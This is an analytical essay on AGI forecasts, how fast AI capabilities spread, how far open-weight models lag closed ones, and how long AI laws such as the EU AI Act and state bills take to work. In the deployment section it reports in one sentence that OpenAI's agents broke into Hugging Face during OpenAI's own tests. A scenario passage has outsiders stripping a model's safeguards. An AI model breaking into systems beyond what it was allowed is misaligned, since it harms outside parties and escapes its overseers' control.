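In July 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that companies would probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert date of 2050 assumes that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median panellist put the chance of that at 80 per cent. Half of 80 per cent is 40 per cent, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and the unconditional chance reaches 50 per cent only later. Comparing 2050 directly with Metaculus's 2032 therefore understates the gap between the two forecasts.

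Some of the gap between Metaculus and the Institute comes from their definitions. A system that passed all of Metaculus's tests could still fail to meet the Institute's definition if it were worse than a good tax lawyer at tax law. Metaculus also requires the system to assemble a model car, which the Institute doesn't.

### How much wording matters

The two AI Impacts dates in the table are 56 years apart, though they come from the same survey. The gap was wider in the 2023 round, by Grace and colleagues, where the median dates were 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Respondents in that round gave the first a 10 per cent chance of happening by 2027 and the second a 10 per cent chance by 2037.

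AI Impacts counts labour as fully automated when, for any occupation, machines *could be built* to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring deployment as well as capability, but this definition also concerns only capability, so it doesn't support explaining the gap by the deployment lag. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the two dates should be nearly the same.

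Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people picture a nurse or a judge, while "task" makes them picture something small. The respondents' two answers can't both be good forecasts. An official can use the same survey to argue for a deadline in the 2040s or around the end of the century, so there is reason to be suspicious of anyone who quotes only one of the dates.

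### Old predictions of AGI

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2015). More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of the year of the prediction. That range is close enough to interest people but distant enough that few will check the prediction. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts and to those of earlier predictions that had already failed. Sarma and colleagues caution that the dataset is small.

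Later surveys allow a check on whether experts still just say "in about twenty years". If they did, the date would move back by a year every year. AI Impacts' respondents have moved it forward each time:

| Survey year | 50% date for machines better at every task | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The last two answers fall within 15 to 25 years, but this is not the old pattern. The pattern would return if the date stayed about eighteen years away in future surveys.

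*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports an earlier survey, from 2012 and 2013, that asked about an easier target, machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of such machines by 2040 to 2050. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in 2024 gave about the same date for machines that beat people at everything, so expectations have risen even though the dates are similar.

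The median date moved by twelve years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were only fourteen months apart, so the respondents as a group did not know the date to within a decade. AI Impacts also found that individual respondents disagreed widely. Three revisions in the same direction suggest that respondents have been slow to react to AI progress, though three is a small number. If they had used the evidence well, they would already have allowed for any change they could foresee, and some revisions should have gone the other way.

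Forecast dates have sometimes moved later too. Metaculus's forecast for the first general AI system moved from about 2070 in 2020 to 2031 in December 2024, as Benjamin Todd reported in *Shrinking AGI Timelines* (2025). But by early 2026 it had moved later, to about 2033, and in July it was October 2032. Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025.

Executives have made some of the boldest forecasts. In late 2024 Elon Musk thought AI would probably be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. In January 2025 Amodei predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted both forecasts with the more cautious ones of LEAP's experts. Amodei's forecast has a year left. Musk's date has passed, and most researchers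 would probably say he was wrong. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent of the 103 researchers Cybernews polled in October 2026 thought AGI already existed. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for, which is an easier standard than Musk's.

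The poll is small, and Cybernews does not claim that the sample was random. About a fifth of the respondents think AGI has already arrived, while the rest, who read the same definition in the same week, think it hasn't or aren't sure. This disagreement suggests that a vague AGI forecast may be impossible to score even after its date has passed.

### Forecasts that people have scored

Forecasts of exact test results are easier to judge. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems). *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares their forecasts for June 2022 with the actual scores.

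| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something V2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack (recognising images that someone has subtly altered) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

AI systems scored about 50 per cent on MATH three years before 2025, when the forecasters had expected it. The forecasters were close on video, and slightly too optimistic about how well AI systems would resist deliberate attempts to fool them. That resistance matters a great deal for safety, and its slower progress shows that the early MATH result can't be generalized to all of AI.

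The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered short-range questions as well as questions about catastrophes by 2100. The Institute scored the questions that had come due by mid-2025 and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The experts had given an 8.6 per cent chance, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent, that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Leading systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on politics and economics, where it may help to assume that things will change slowly, but that assumption made their AI forecasts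 worse.

Few of LEAP's questions have come due because it began only in 2025. The Institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest LEAP's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

METR's trend line has also underestimated the pace of progress. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have grown from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 16 hours in about October 2026. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and found a horizon of at least 16 hours.

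This fits the claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) that AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. But people who expected very fast progress have overestimated it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, found that AI had advanced at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace on the measures it could quantify, though most of the descriptive predictions for 2025 were on schedule. The scenario has an AI system outperforming the best human programmers in March 2027. At the slower pace, this would happen around March 2028.

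The grade is limited evidence because the authors assigned it themselves, though they published a result that went against them, and because it covers only the first nine months of a scenario in which most of the major events come later. The error it found, progress a third slower than forecast, is also much smaller than the error on MATH. Someone who planned for the pace in *AI 2027* would have been better prepared for 2025 than someone who planned for the superforecasters' view of the Mathematical Olympiad.

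### Forecasts of other technologies

AGI forecasts usually cover ten years or more, but none of the scored AI forecasts above covers more than about three. Studies of older technologies cover longer periods.

Richard Albright examined 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely before the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), he reported that judges considered fewer than half of the forecasts both good and timely. For computers and communications, the share was about 80 per cent. Albright attributed this to steady, long-lasting improvement in the underlying components, which made the direction of change easier to foresee.

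In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They rated the overall accuracy as quite high, but it differed greatly between forecasts about handling information and forecasts about physical effects.

Carie Mullins and three colleagues compared forecasting methods in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013). They found that:

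- forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate;
- quantitative methods were best at predicting *when* something would happen;
- experts were best at predicting *whether* it would happen;
- forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

This would favour trend lines over surveys for setting a deadline, as long as the trend measures the right thing. It also doesn't support the idea that technology forecasters are always too optimistic or always too cautious.

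These studies are more encouraging than the record of AGI forecasts, but their results are hard to apply to AGI. Many of the forecasts they cover concerned things that engineers already knew how to build in principle. Judges also had to decide years later whether loosely worded forecasts had come true, and lenient judging produces high scores. A forecast that a technology would exist by 2000 can count as correct even if the technology arrived in 1975, but a policy deadline that was off by 25 years would be useless.

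In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued that long-range predictions of security threats repeatedly fail and that officials will keep asking for them anyway. He wanted the Pentagon to continue forecasting but to buy equipment and organise itself on the assumption that the forecasts will be wrong, for instance by choosing systems it can adapt quickly.

### From short-term accuracy to AGI

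A good record of forecasting benchmarks a year ahead should make a forecaster's AGI date somewhat more credible. AGI, if it comes, will probably follow a series of smaller advances, and someone who keeps misjudging those advances has probably misjudged the pace of progress. The repeated underestimates on mathematics are a reason to move the cautious forecasts somewhat earlier, and the AI Futures Project's result is a reason to move the boldest ones somewhat later.

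Short-term results are often weak evidence about whose AGI date is right, because people with very different dates often make similar short-term forecasts. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2050. The first gives an 80 per cent chance that a model will pass some test next year, and the second gives 60 per cent. If the model passes, an observer who had thought both equally likely to be right would now give the first a 57 per cent chance (80/140). Many such results would add up if they were independent, but AI benchmark results tend to move together. One better training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and science, so several results may provide little more evidence than one.

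In the tournament, the Institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and how much risk they saw in the long run. An outsider therefore could not use the tournament's record to decide whether to believe the superforecasters or the experts about AI. The two groups still disagreed after months of structured argument.

High scores may also overstate ability. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option in MMLU questions 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. A forecaster could predict the score perfectly and still learn little about whether the model can do the work the exam is supposed to represent.

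Small errors in the estimated doubling time also add up over longer forecasts. A doubling time of seven months instead of four moves the forecast date back by three months if AGI is one doubling away, and by two and a half years if it is ten away. Nobody knows how many more doublings AGI requires, or whether doublings are the right thing to count.

The RAND team rates the evidence that forecasts have moved earlier as highly robust but gives specific dates a low robustness rating. The low rating for dates seems right. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters share much of the same information. Metaculus users read METR's charts, the AI Futures Project builds them into its model, and survey respondents see the same product launches as everyone else. If METR's tasks turn out to measure the wrong thing, several of the methods will be wrong for the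 same reason.

Short-term calibration can therefore support a forecast of a well-defined ability a year or two ahead, such as whether AI systems will complete most day-long programming tasks. For AGI, it supports a wide distribution at best. Alexander, for example, gives a 25% chance that AGI arrives before the end of 2027 and a 25% chance that it arrives after 2045. If those odds are right, a government that times its policy by his median of 2034 has a 25% chance of being at least seven years late and the same chance of being more than a decade early.

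## How long does it take for a new AI capability to come into wide use?

Estimates of the deployment lag differ by decades, as forecasts of AGI do. Some researchers expect AI to change the economy about as slowly as electricity did. Others think very capable AI systems could spread within a few years or less, partly because the systems could do much of the installation work.

### The case for decades

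Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, are the best-known defenders of a long lag. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a lecture based on their 2025 essay of the same name, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades." In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they expect the effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They therefore think that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view.

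They divide the path from research to social change into four stages, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises as invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. For a legal tool, the stages might look like this:

1. **Invention:** researchers find a better way to train models.
2. **Innovation:** a company uses such a model to build a product that searches case law.
3. **Adoption:** lawyers start using the product and learn when to trust it.
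4. **Diffusion:** law firms change how they staff and bill cases, and courts change their rules on what lawyers may file.

Each stage has a different source of delay. Users need time to learn, and safety rules add more time where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor note that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from handing their decisions to a chatbot. Changes to organisations and laws are the hardest to predict because many people have to agree to them. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the cost of not modernising it is enormous.

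These obstacles lie outside the AI system, so Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

### What happened with electricity

Electricity is the usual precedent for a long lag. Inventors had developed the light bulb by 1879, and the first central power stations followed about two years later (Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). In 1900, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in factories. David (1990) remarked that an observer at that time could have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

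The productivity gains from factory electrification came in the 1920s, about four decades after the first power stations. David and Wright (2003) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that for about three decades before 1919, American manufacturing output grew by less than 1 per cent a year relative to the capital and labour that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year. Electricity's share of factory power rose over the same decade from just over 50 per cent to nearly 80 per cent.

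David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. Owners had little reason to scrap a steam-powered factory, which ran its machines from heavy rotating shafts. At first they just added electric motors to turn sections of the shafts. The large gains came when firms built new factories in which each machine had its own motor. They could then put the machines on a single floor, in the order that materials passed through them.

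But David and Wright also describe causes that had little to do with reorganising factories. Electricity became much cheaper only after 1914 to 1917, once large regional utilities had mostly escaped regulation by town governments. Mass immigration from Europe ended at about the same time. By the early 1920s, real industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier, so employers had more to gain from raising productivity.

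Newer research suggests that factories gained quickly once they could get electricity. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared industries and counties between 1890 and 1940, using their distance from early hydroelectric plants. It found "rapid and long-lasting" gains in labour productivity, and organisational changes that followed quickly. *Gains from factory electrification*, a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, found that factories were more likely to electrify if they were near hydropower plants or if they were incorporated, since incorporation made it easier to raise money.

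If these studies are right, many factories were slow to electrify because they lacked a power line or a loan. Most firms already have the internet connection and computers they need to use AI, so they can avoid much of that delay. They may still have to reorganise, but the evidence that this must take decades is weaker than the usual account suggests. The history of electricity is still a good reason to expect a lag in AI adoption, but it does not reliably show how long that lag will be.

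### The case for a short lag

Sarma and colleagues set out the opposing view, that AI could spread quickly. Developers can offer new software to millions of people at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Competition also puts pressure on companies and governments to adopt AI before their rivals do. The most important argument is that future AI systems might be capable enough to adapt to an organisation, learn on the job, and solve the problems that hold up their own deployment.

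A firm doesn't reorganise when it hires an accountant, because she learns its software and habits. If an AI system could do the same, the firm could skip much of the reorganisation that electricity required. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that AI must therefore follow the same course as past technologies.

The two sides are partly talking about different obstacles. A capable AI system could probably help a firm work out how to use it, but it could not give itself a medical licence, and it would need robots to lay bricks. Public opposition could also slow deployment, however well the system works. The lag is therefore likely to be much shorter for a software company than for a hospital using the same system.

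### What the figures for 2025 and 2026 show

Many people use AI, but user counts don't measure how much they use it in their work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ChatGPT's widely cited early user count reflects people who were curious enough to try a free product, and they note that it had only about 200 million users a year later. That comparison now looks out of date, since OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

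A new AI capability can go almost unused for a year and then spread quickly when a developer changes a default setting. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. Until late 2025 it asked about use in producing goods or services. It then widened the question to any business function, so a chart that joins the two series shows a jump that is partly due to the change in wording.

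On either question, a firm can count as a user even if it uses AI for very little. Electricity's share of factory power measured how much of the work electricity did, so the two kinds of figure can't be compared directly.

Two studies that Sarma and colleagues cite help to explain why wide use may bring only small gains:

- In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks that suited the model, but substantially worse work on tasks that didn't.
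- In a trial by METR, experienced programmers using AI tools from early 2025 were 19 per cent slower, although they believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster.

METR's result is weak evidence about today's much better tools, but it is still a reason to distrust firms' estimates of their own gains. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that gains are also small because earlier technology has already sped up much of the work that AI takes on, and regulation or other outside constraints often keep the real bottlenecks in place.

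The labour market has changed less than one might expect from the adoption figures. Sarma and colleagues cite a Danish study that found minimal effects up to early 2024. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement in the United States, but found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. AI may not explain the whole gap. But an employer can stop hiring juniors long before reorganising the firm, so some workers may feel the effects years before others.

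Economists' theory of a "productivity J-curve" could explain why productivity figures are weak despite rapid adoption. Under this theory, firms first spend time and money on training and new ways of working, which produce little measurable output, and the gains appear later. But early in the curve, the productivity figures look the same as those for a technology that will never deliver much. Sarma and colleagues think the dispute may be hard to settle gradually, because today's figures are weak evidence about systems that could overcome their own deployment problems.

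Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that deep integration of the AI systems of 2026 takes much longer than access to them, but the figures don't establish that it takes decades. A planner could reasonably expect the main economic effects of these systems to take between several years and a few decades, and should put some weight on a much shorter lag for systems that can do a whole job.

### The lag depends on the harm

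A government doesn't have to settle this debate to address some risks. For example, a criminal can use an AI system to attack a hospital whether or not the hospital has adopted AI. Slow adoption across the economy is also no reason to delay rules on existing harms. A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against problems such as deepfakes.

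The lag is shortest inside the company that develops the system, because its staff can use a new model before anyone else. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figures deserve some caution, but even half that growth would be very fast for an ordinary firm. Internal use can also harm outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests.

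Sarma and colleagues describe a future in which capabilities improve rapidly inside companies while the economy changes slowly. Some researchers find this especially worrying because outsiders would see little of the progress until the companies decided to release it, and governments would get no warning from economic statistics.

*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Brussels think tank CFG, illustrates how some lags can last years while others last months. One scenario assumes that integrating AI into complex business processes takes "years, not months". In one of its two endings, a company develops a much more reliable AI agent in 2027, and a rival publishes a comparable model four months later. By December, outsiders have removed that model's safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. The model's developer urges everyone to improve their cybersecurity, but few listen.

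A single capability can therefore require several deadlines. Suppose a system that can do most programming work arrives in January 2027. The last column gives the date by which a policy would have to be working.

| Harm | Assumed lag | Policy needed by |
|---|---|---|
| The system causes damage while its developer is using it | About zero | January 2027 |
| Criminals use a copy that anyone can download | 4 to 8 months | May to September 2027 |
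| Many programmers lose their jobs | 5 to 15 years | 2032 to 2042 |

The labour lag is only an illustration, but there are measurements behind the four to eight months.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the files needed to run it. Anyone with suitable hardware can then use it, modify it and try to remove its safeguards.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It measures the gap on an index that combines many benchmarks. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months, and it reported in the June issue of *The Epoch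 Brief* (2026) that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

The lag of open-weight models varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's four months would give eight, the top of the Institute's range.

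Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, says that the standard comparisons run models in simple set-ups, without the coding tools that companies train them to use. It isn't clear whether better set-ups would widen the gap or narrow it. Epoch's index measures general ability, so the lag for a particular danger, such as help with making a virus, could be longer or shorter. The average lag also depends on a few companies, which could stop publishing their best models or start publishing them sooner.

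### Adaptation buffers

Defenders can use the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available to prepare for it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this period an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to proposals to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals indefinitely.

She thinks trying to control a fixed level of AI ability permanently would fail because the cost of matching it soon falls, although training the best model in the world costs more each year. Something that required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Inspectors can find the clusters, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller computers, and the controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

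Toner therefore wants governments to use the buffer to make attacks less harmful. They could help power and water companies strengthen their systems against cyberattacks, and support defensive software that uses the newest AI before attackers can get it. To limit the harm from biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. She offers these ideas only as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

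Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already made a more general version of the argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. They argue that controlling which systems exist and who gets them becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks beneficial uses as well as harmful ones.

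An adaptation buffer is the window for policy between the time when experts can clearly foresee what criminals will soon be able to do and the time when criminals can do it. People can move both ends of this window, and Toner would start it earlier by testing for dangerous abilities sooner and end it later by delaying the release of open-weight copies.

Suppose open-weight copies appear four months after a new capability, and a defensive measure takes a year to put in place. To have the measure ready when the copies appear, a government would have to start work eight months before the capability existed. If the copies took eight months to appear, it would have to start four months before. The government would still need a forecast, but only of a specific ability less than a year ahead. Delaying open release by another eight months in the first case would let the government wait until it had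 seen the capability before starting work.

Claude Mythos Preview may have given software companies a buffer of this kind. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that disclosures spiked around the time the model appeared, with 21 notable organisations disclosing about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities. This suggests defenders were using AI to find flaws at scale. But disclosing a flaw also tells attackers about it, so the buffer helps only if people install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw.

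For biological weapons, Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer period had already begun. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. If open-weight models followed after the usual lag, the buffer period would end within about a year of her post, which is very little time to expand vaccine production or disease monitoring.

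Toner also warns that a buffer can end without notice if someone finds a technique that makes an already downloaded model far more capable. She would not be optimistic about adaptation if several new threats arrived together within a few years. She is even less confident that it would work if people lost control of the AI systems themselves. That could happen inside the developer's company before anyone else had a copy, in which case there might be no buffer at all.

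## How long does it take to make AI policy and put it into force?

The usual gap before open-weight copies appear, four to eight months, is shorter than most legislatures need to pass a law. Passing it is also only part of the work, because the policy lead time runs until the rule works in practice. It has six parts:

1. **Recognising the problem:** officials or legislators decide that something needs a policy.
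2. **Drafting:** they write a proposal.
3. **Passage:** a legislature debates, amends and adopts it.
4. **Standards and staffing:** technical bodies work out how companies can comply, and governments hire people to supervise them.
5. **Application:** companies have to obey the rule.
6. **Enforcement:** an authority can investigate companies and punish breaches.

The parts of this process can overlap, and a quoted duration often covers only one of them. For example, the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* gives a figure of "over three years" for the EU's AI Act, which covers only its passage.

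### The EU AI Act from start to finish

In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws, and the Parliament and the Council (which represents national governments) negotiate and adopt them. The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these stand alone, such as software that screens job applicants, and others are part of products such as lifts and medical devices. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. Most of the dates here come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

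| Part | Step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the problem | Commission sets out its approach in a White Paper | February 2020 |
| Drafting | Commission publishes its proposal | 21 April 2021 |
| Passage | Council and Parliament reach a deal | December 2023 |
| | Council gives final approval | 21 May 2024 |
| | Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 |
| Standards and staffing | Deadline for countries to name supervisors, which many missed | 2 August 2025 |
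| Application | Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 |
| | Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| | Duties for high-risk systems in products | 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) |
| Enforcement | Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |

The EU AI Act took 37 months to pass. That is less than half of the 79 months between the Commission's proposal and the date when a company that sells recruitment software will have to meet the high-risk duties. Some systems will have even longer, because a company that already sells a given type of high-risk system before the deadline can generally keep selling it without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design.

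### What the 2021 draft assumed about AI

The Commission wrote its draft for AI that companies would sell to do one job. Software for screening job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter would not, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, explains in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026). A system's category depended on its "intended purpose", which the company would state in its instructions and advertising. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) notes that the Commission adapted its assessment system from product safety law. That approach suits products such as lifts, whose manufacturers know what people will use them for.

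Policymakers came to think of AI as statistical software that did not act on its own and whose harms came mostly from bad data. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces this view to the scandals of the late 2010s. One concerned COMPAS, software that scored American defendants on their risk of reoffending, mainly by statistical regression. Another concerned Cambridge Analytica, which used correlations between Facebook likes and personality traits to target political advertising.

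The Commission's proposal in effect contained a forecast about deployment, namely that the company making an AI system would decide what it was for. That forecast was already out of date when the Commission published the proposal. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model with no particular intended purpose, ten months earlier, and users decide much of what such general-purpose models are for. The Commission kept the approach of its White Paper anyway, a choice Boine and Rolnick call path dependence.

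Uuk disputes the popular account that ChatGPT took the negotiators by surprise in November 2022. His institute and others had pointed out the gap in August 2021, and the Slovenian presidency of the Council suggested separate treatment for general-purpose AI that November. Uuk helped to shape these rules, so he has an interest in defending them, but the dates support him. The Council settled a position that included duties for general-purpose systems on 6 December 2022, too soon for ChatGPT to have inspired it. MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* points out that this was six days after ChatGPT's release.

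But the Council left the details for the Commission to write later. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the Parliament's text of June 2023 was the first to take full account of general-purpose AI. They call it one of the most controversial subjects in the talks, which ended that December with a 36-hour session. Specialists had recognised the problem well over a year before ChatGPT's release gave politicians a reason to deal with it.

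Adding these models to a law already under negotiation saved time, because a separate law would have had to start with drafting. The Commission could enforce the new duties just over three years after the Parliament adopted its text. But Boine and Rolnick thought the additions in the Parliament's version fitted badly, because the rest of the law still depended on intended purposes. The negotiators later changed that version.

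### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, among other things, but companies also need to know which tests will show that their systems meet these requirements. Technical standards are supposed to supply those tests, but they were late. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which set the new dates, European Union legislators blamed the postponement on the missing standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. They concluded that keeping the August 2026 date would raise companies' costs too much.

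Other preparations were also late. The Commission was supposed to explain by 2 February 2026 which systems count as high-risk. It missed that deadline, the second it had missed for this guidance according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*, and in May it published only a draft. In late July, almost a year after the deadline for naming supervisors, the Future of Privacy Forum found that only a limited number of countries had notified the Commission of their official contact points.

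The postponement also had a political motive. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes it as part of a wider campaign to make European companies more competitive by cutting regulation. The Commission estimated that the later dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Telecoms companies wanted a longer delay, until a year after the standards were ready, while consumer groups objected to any delay. The missing standards made the old date hard to keep, and the campaign probably made legislators more willing to drop it.

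The EU postponed the duties because it had underestimated how long standards and staffing would take, so even a perfect forecast of AI progress would not have prevented the delay.

The postponement took only about eight months. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. In the same amendment, legislators banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. This ban was not in the Commission's proposal, and it applies from 2 December 2026, just over a year after that proposal.

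### American states

California's SB 53, which makes large AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, took less than a year from introduction to taking effect. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*.

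This count understates how long California took, because Wiener first introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. According to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*, that bill would have made developers test their most powerful models for hazardous capabilities before release. Newsom vetoed it. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) describes SB 53 as a pared-back successor that also drew on an expert report of June 2025. Counted from the first bill, California took 23 months and ended up with a weaker law than the one first proposed.

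New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois moved faster by copying from other states' laws. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that legislators modelled much of their bill, SB 315, on the California and New York laws. The state Senate passed the bill on 22 May 2026 and the House passed it 110 to 0 five days later, according to AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 Frontier AI Audits*, which cites NBC News. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

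The law's main novelty is that large developers must hire independent auditors every year to check that they comply. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the delay gives developers time to build compliance programmes and combine them with those for the other two states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the duty to have a safety framework also begins in 2028, so in 2027 the law will mostly require disclosure to the state and protect whistleblowers.

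Three states together may be able to regulate AI for the whole country sooner than Congress can. Lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine expects developers to follow the states' rules everywhere because they offer the same models nationwide. OpenAI's Chris Lehane calls this "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026). His company has an interest in uniform rules, and he wants the states to leave national security and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

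States postpone deadlines too. Newsom also signed a bill delaying California's AI Transparency Act, which was due to take effect in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

### Congress, federal agencies and presidents

Several members of Congress had proposed national rules for frontier AI by July 2026, but Congress had passed none by early October. When Congress passes a law, the details often depend on rulemaking, in which a federal agency publishes a draft rule, collects comments and then issues a final version.

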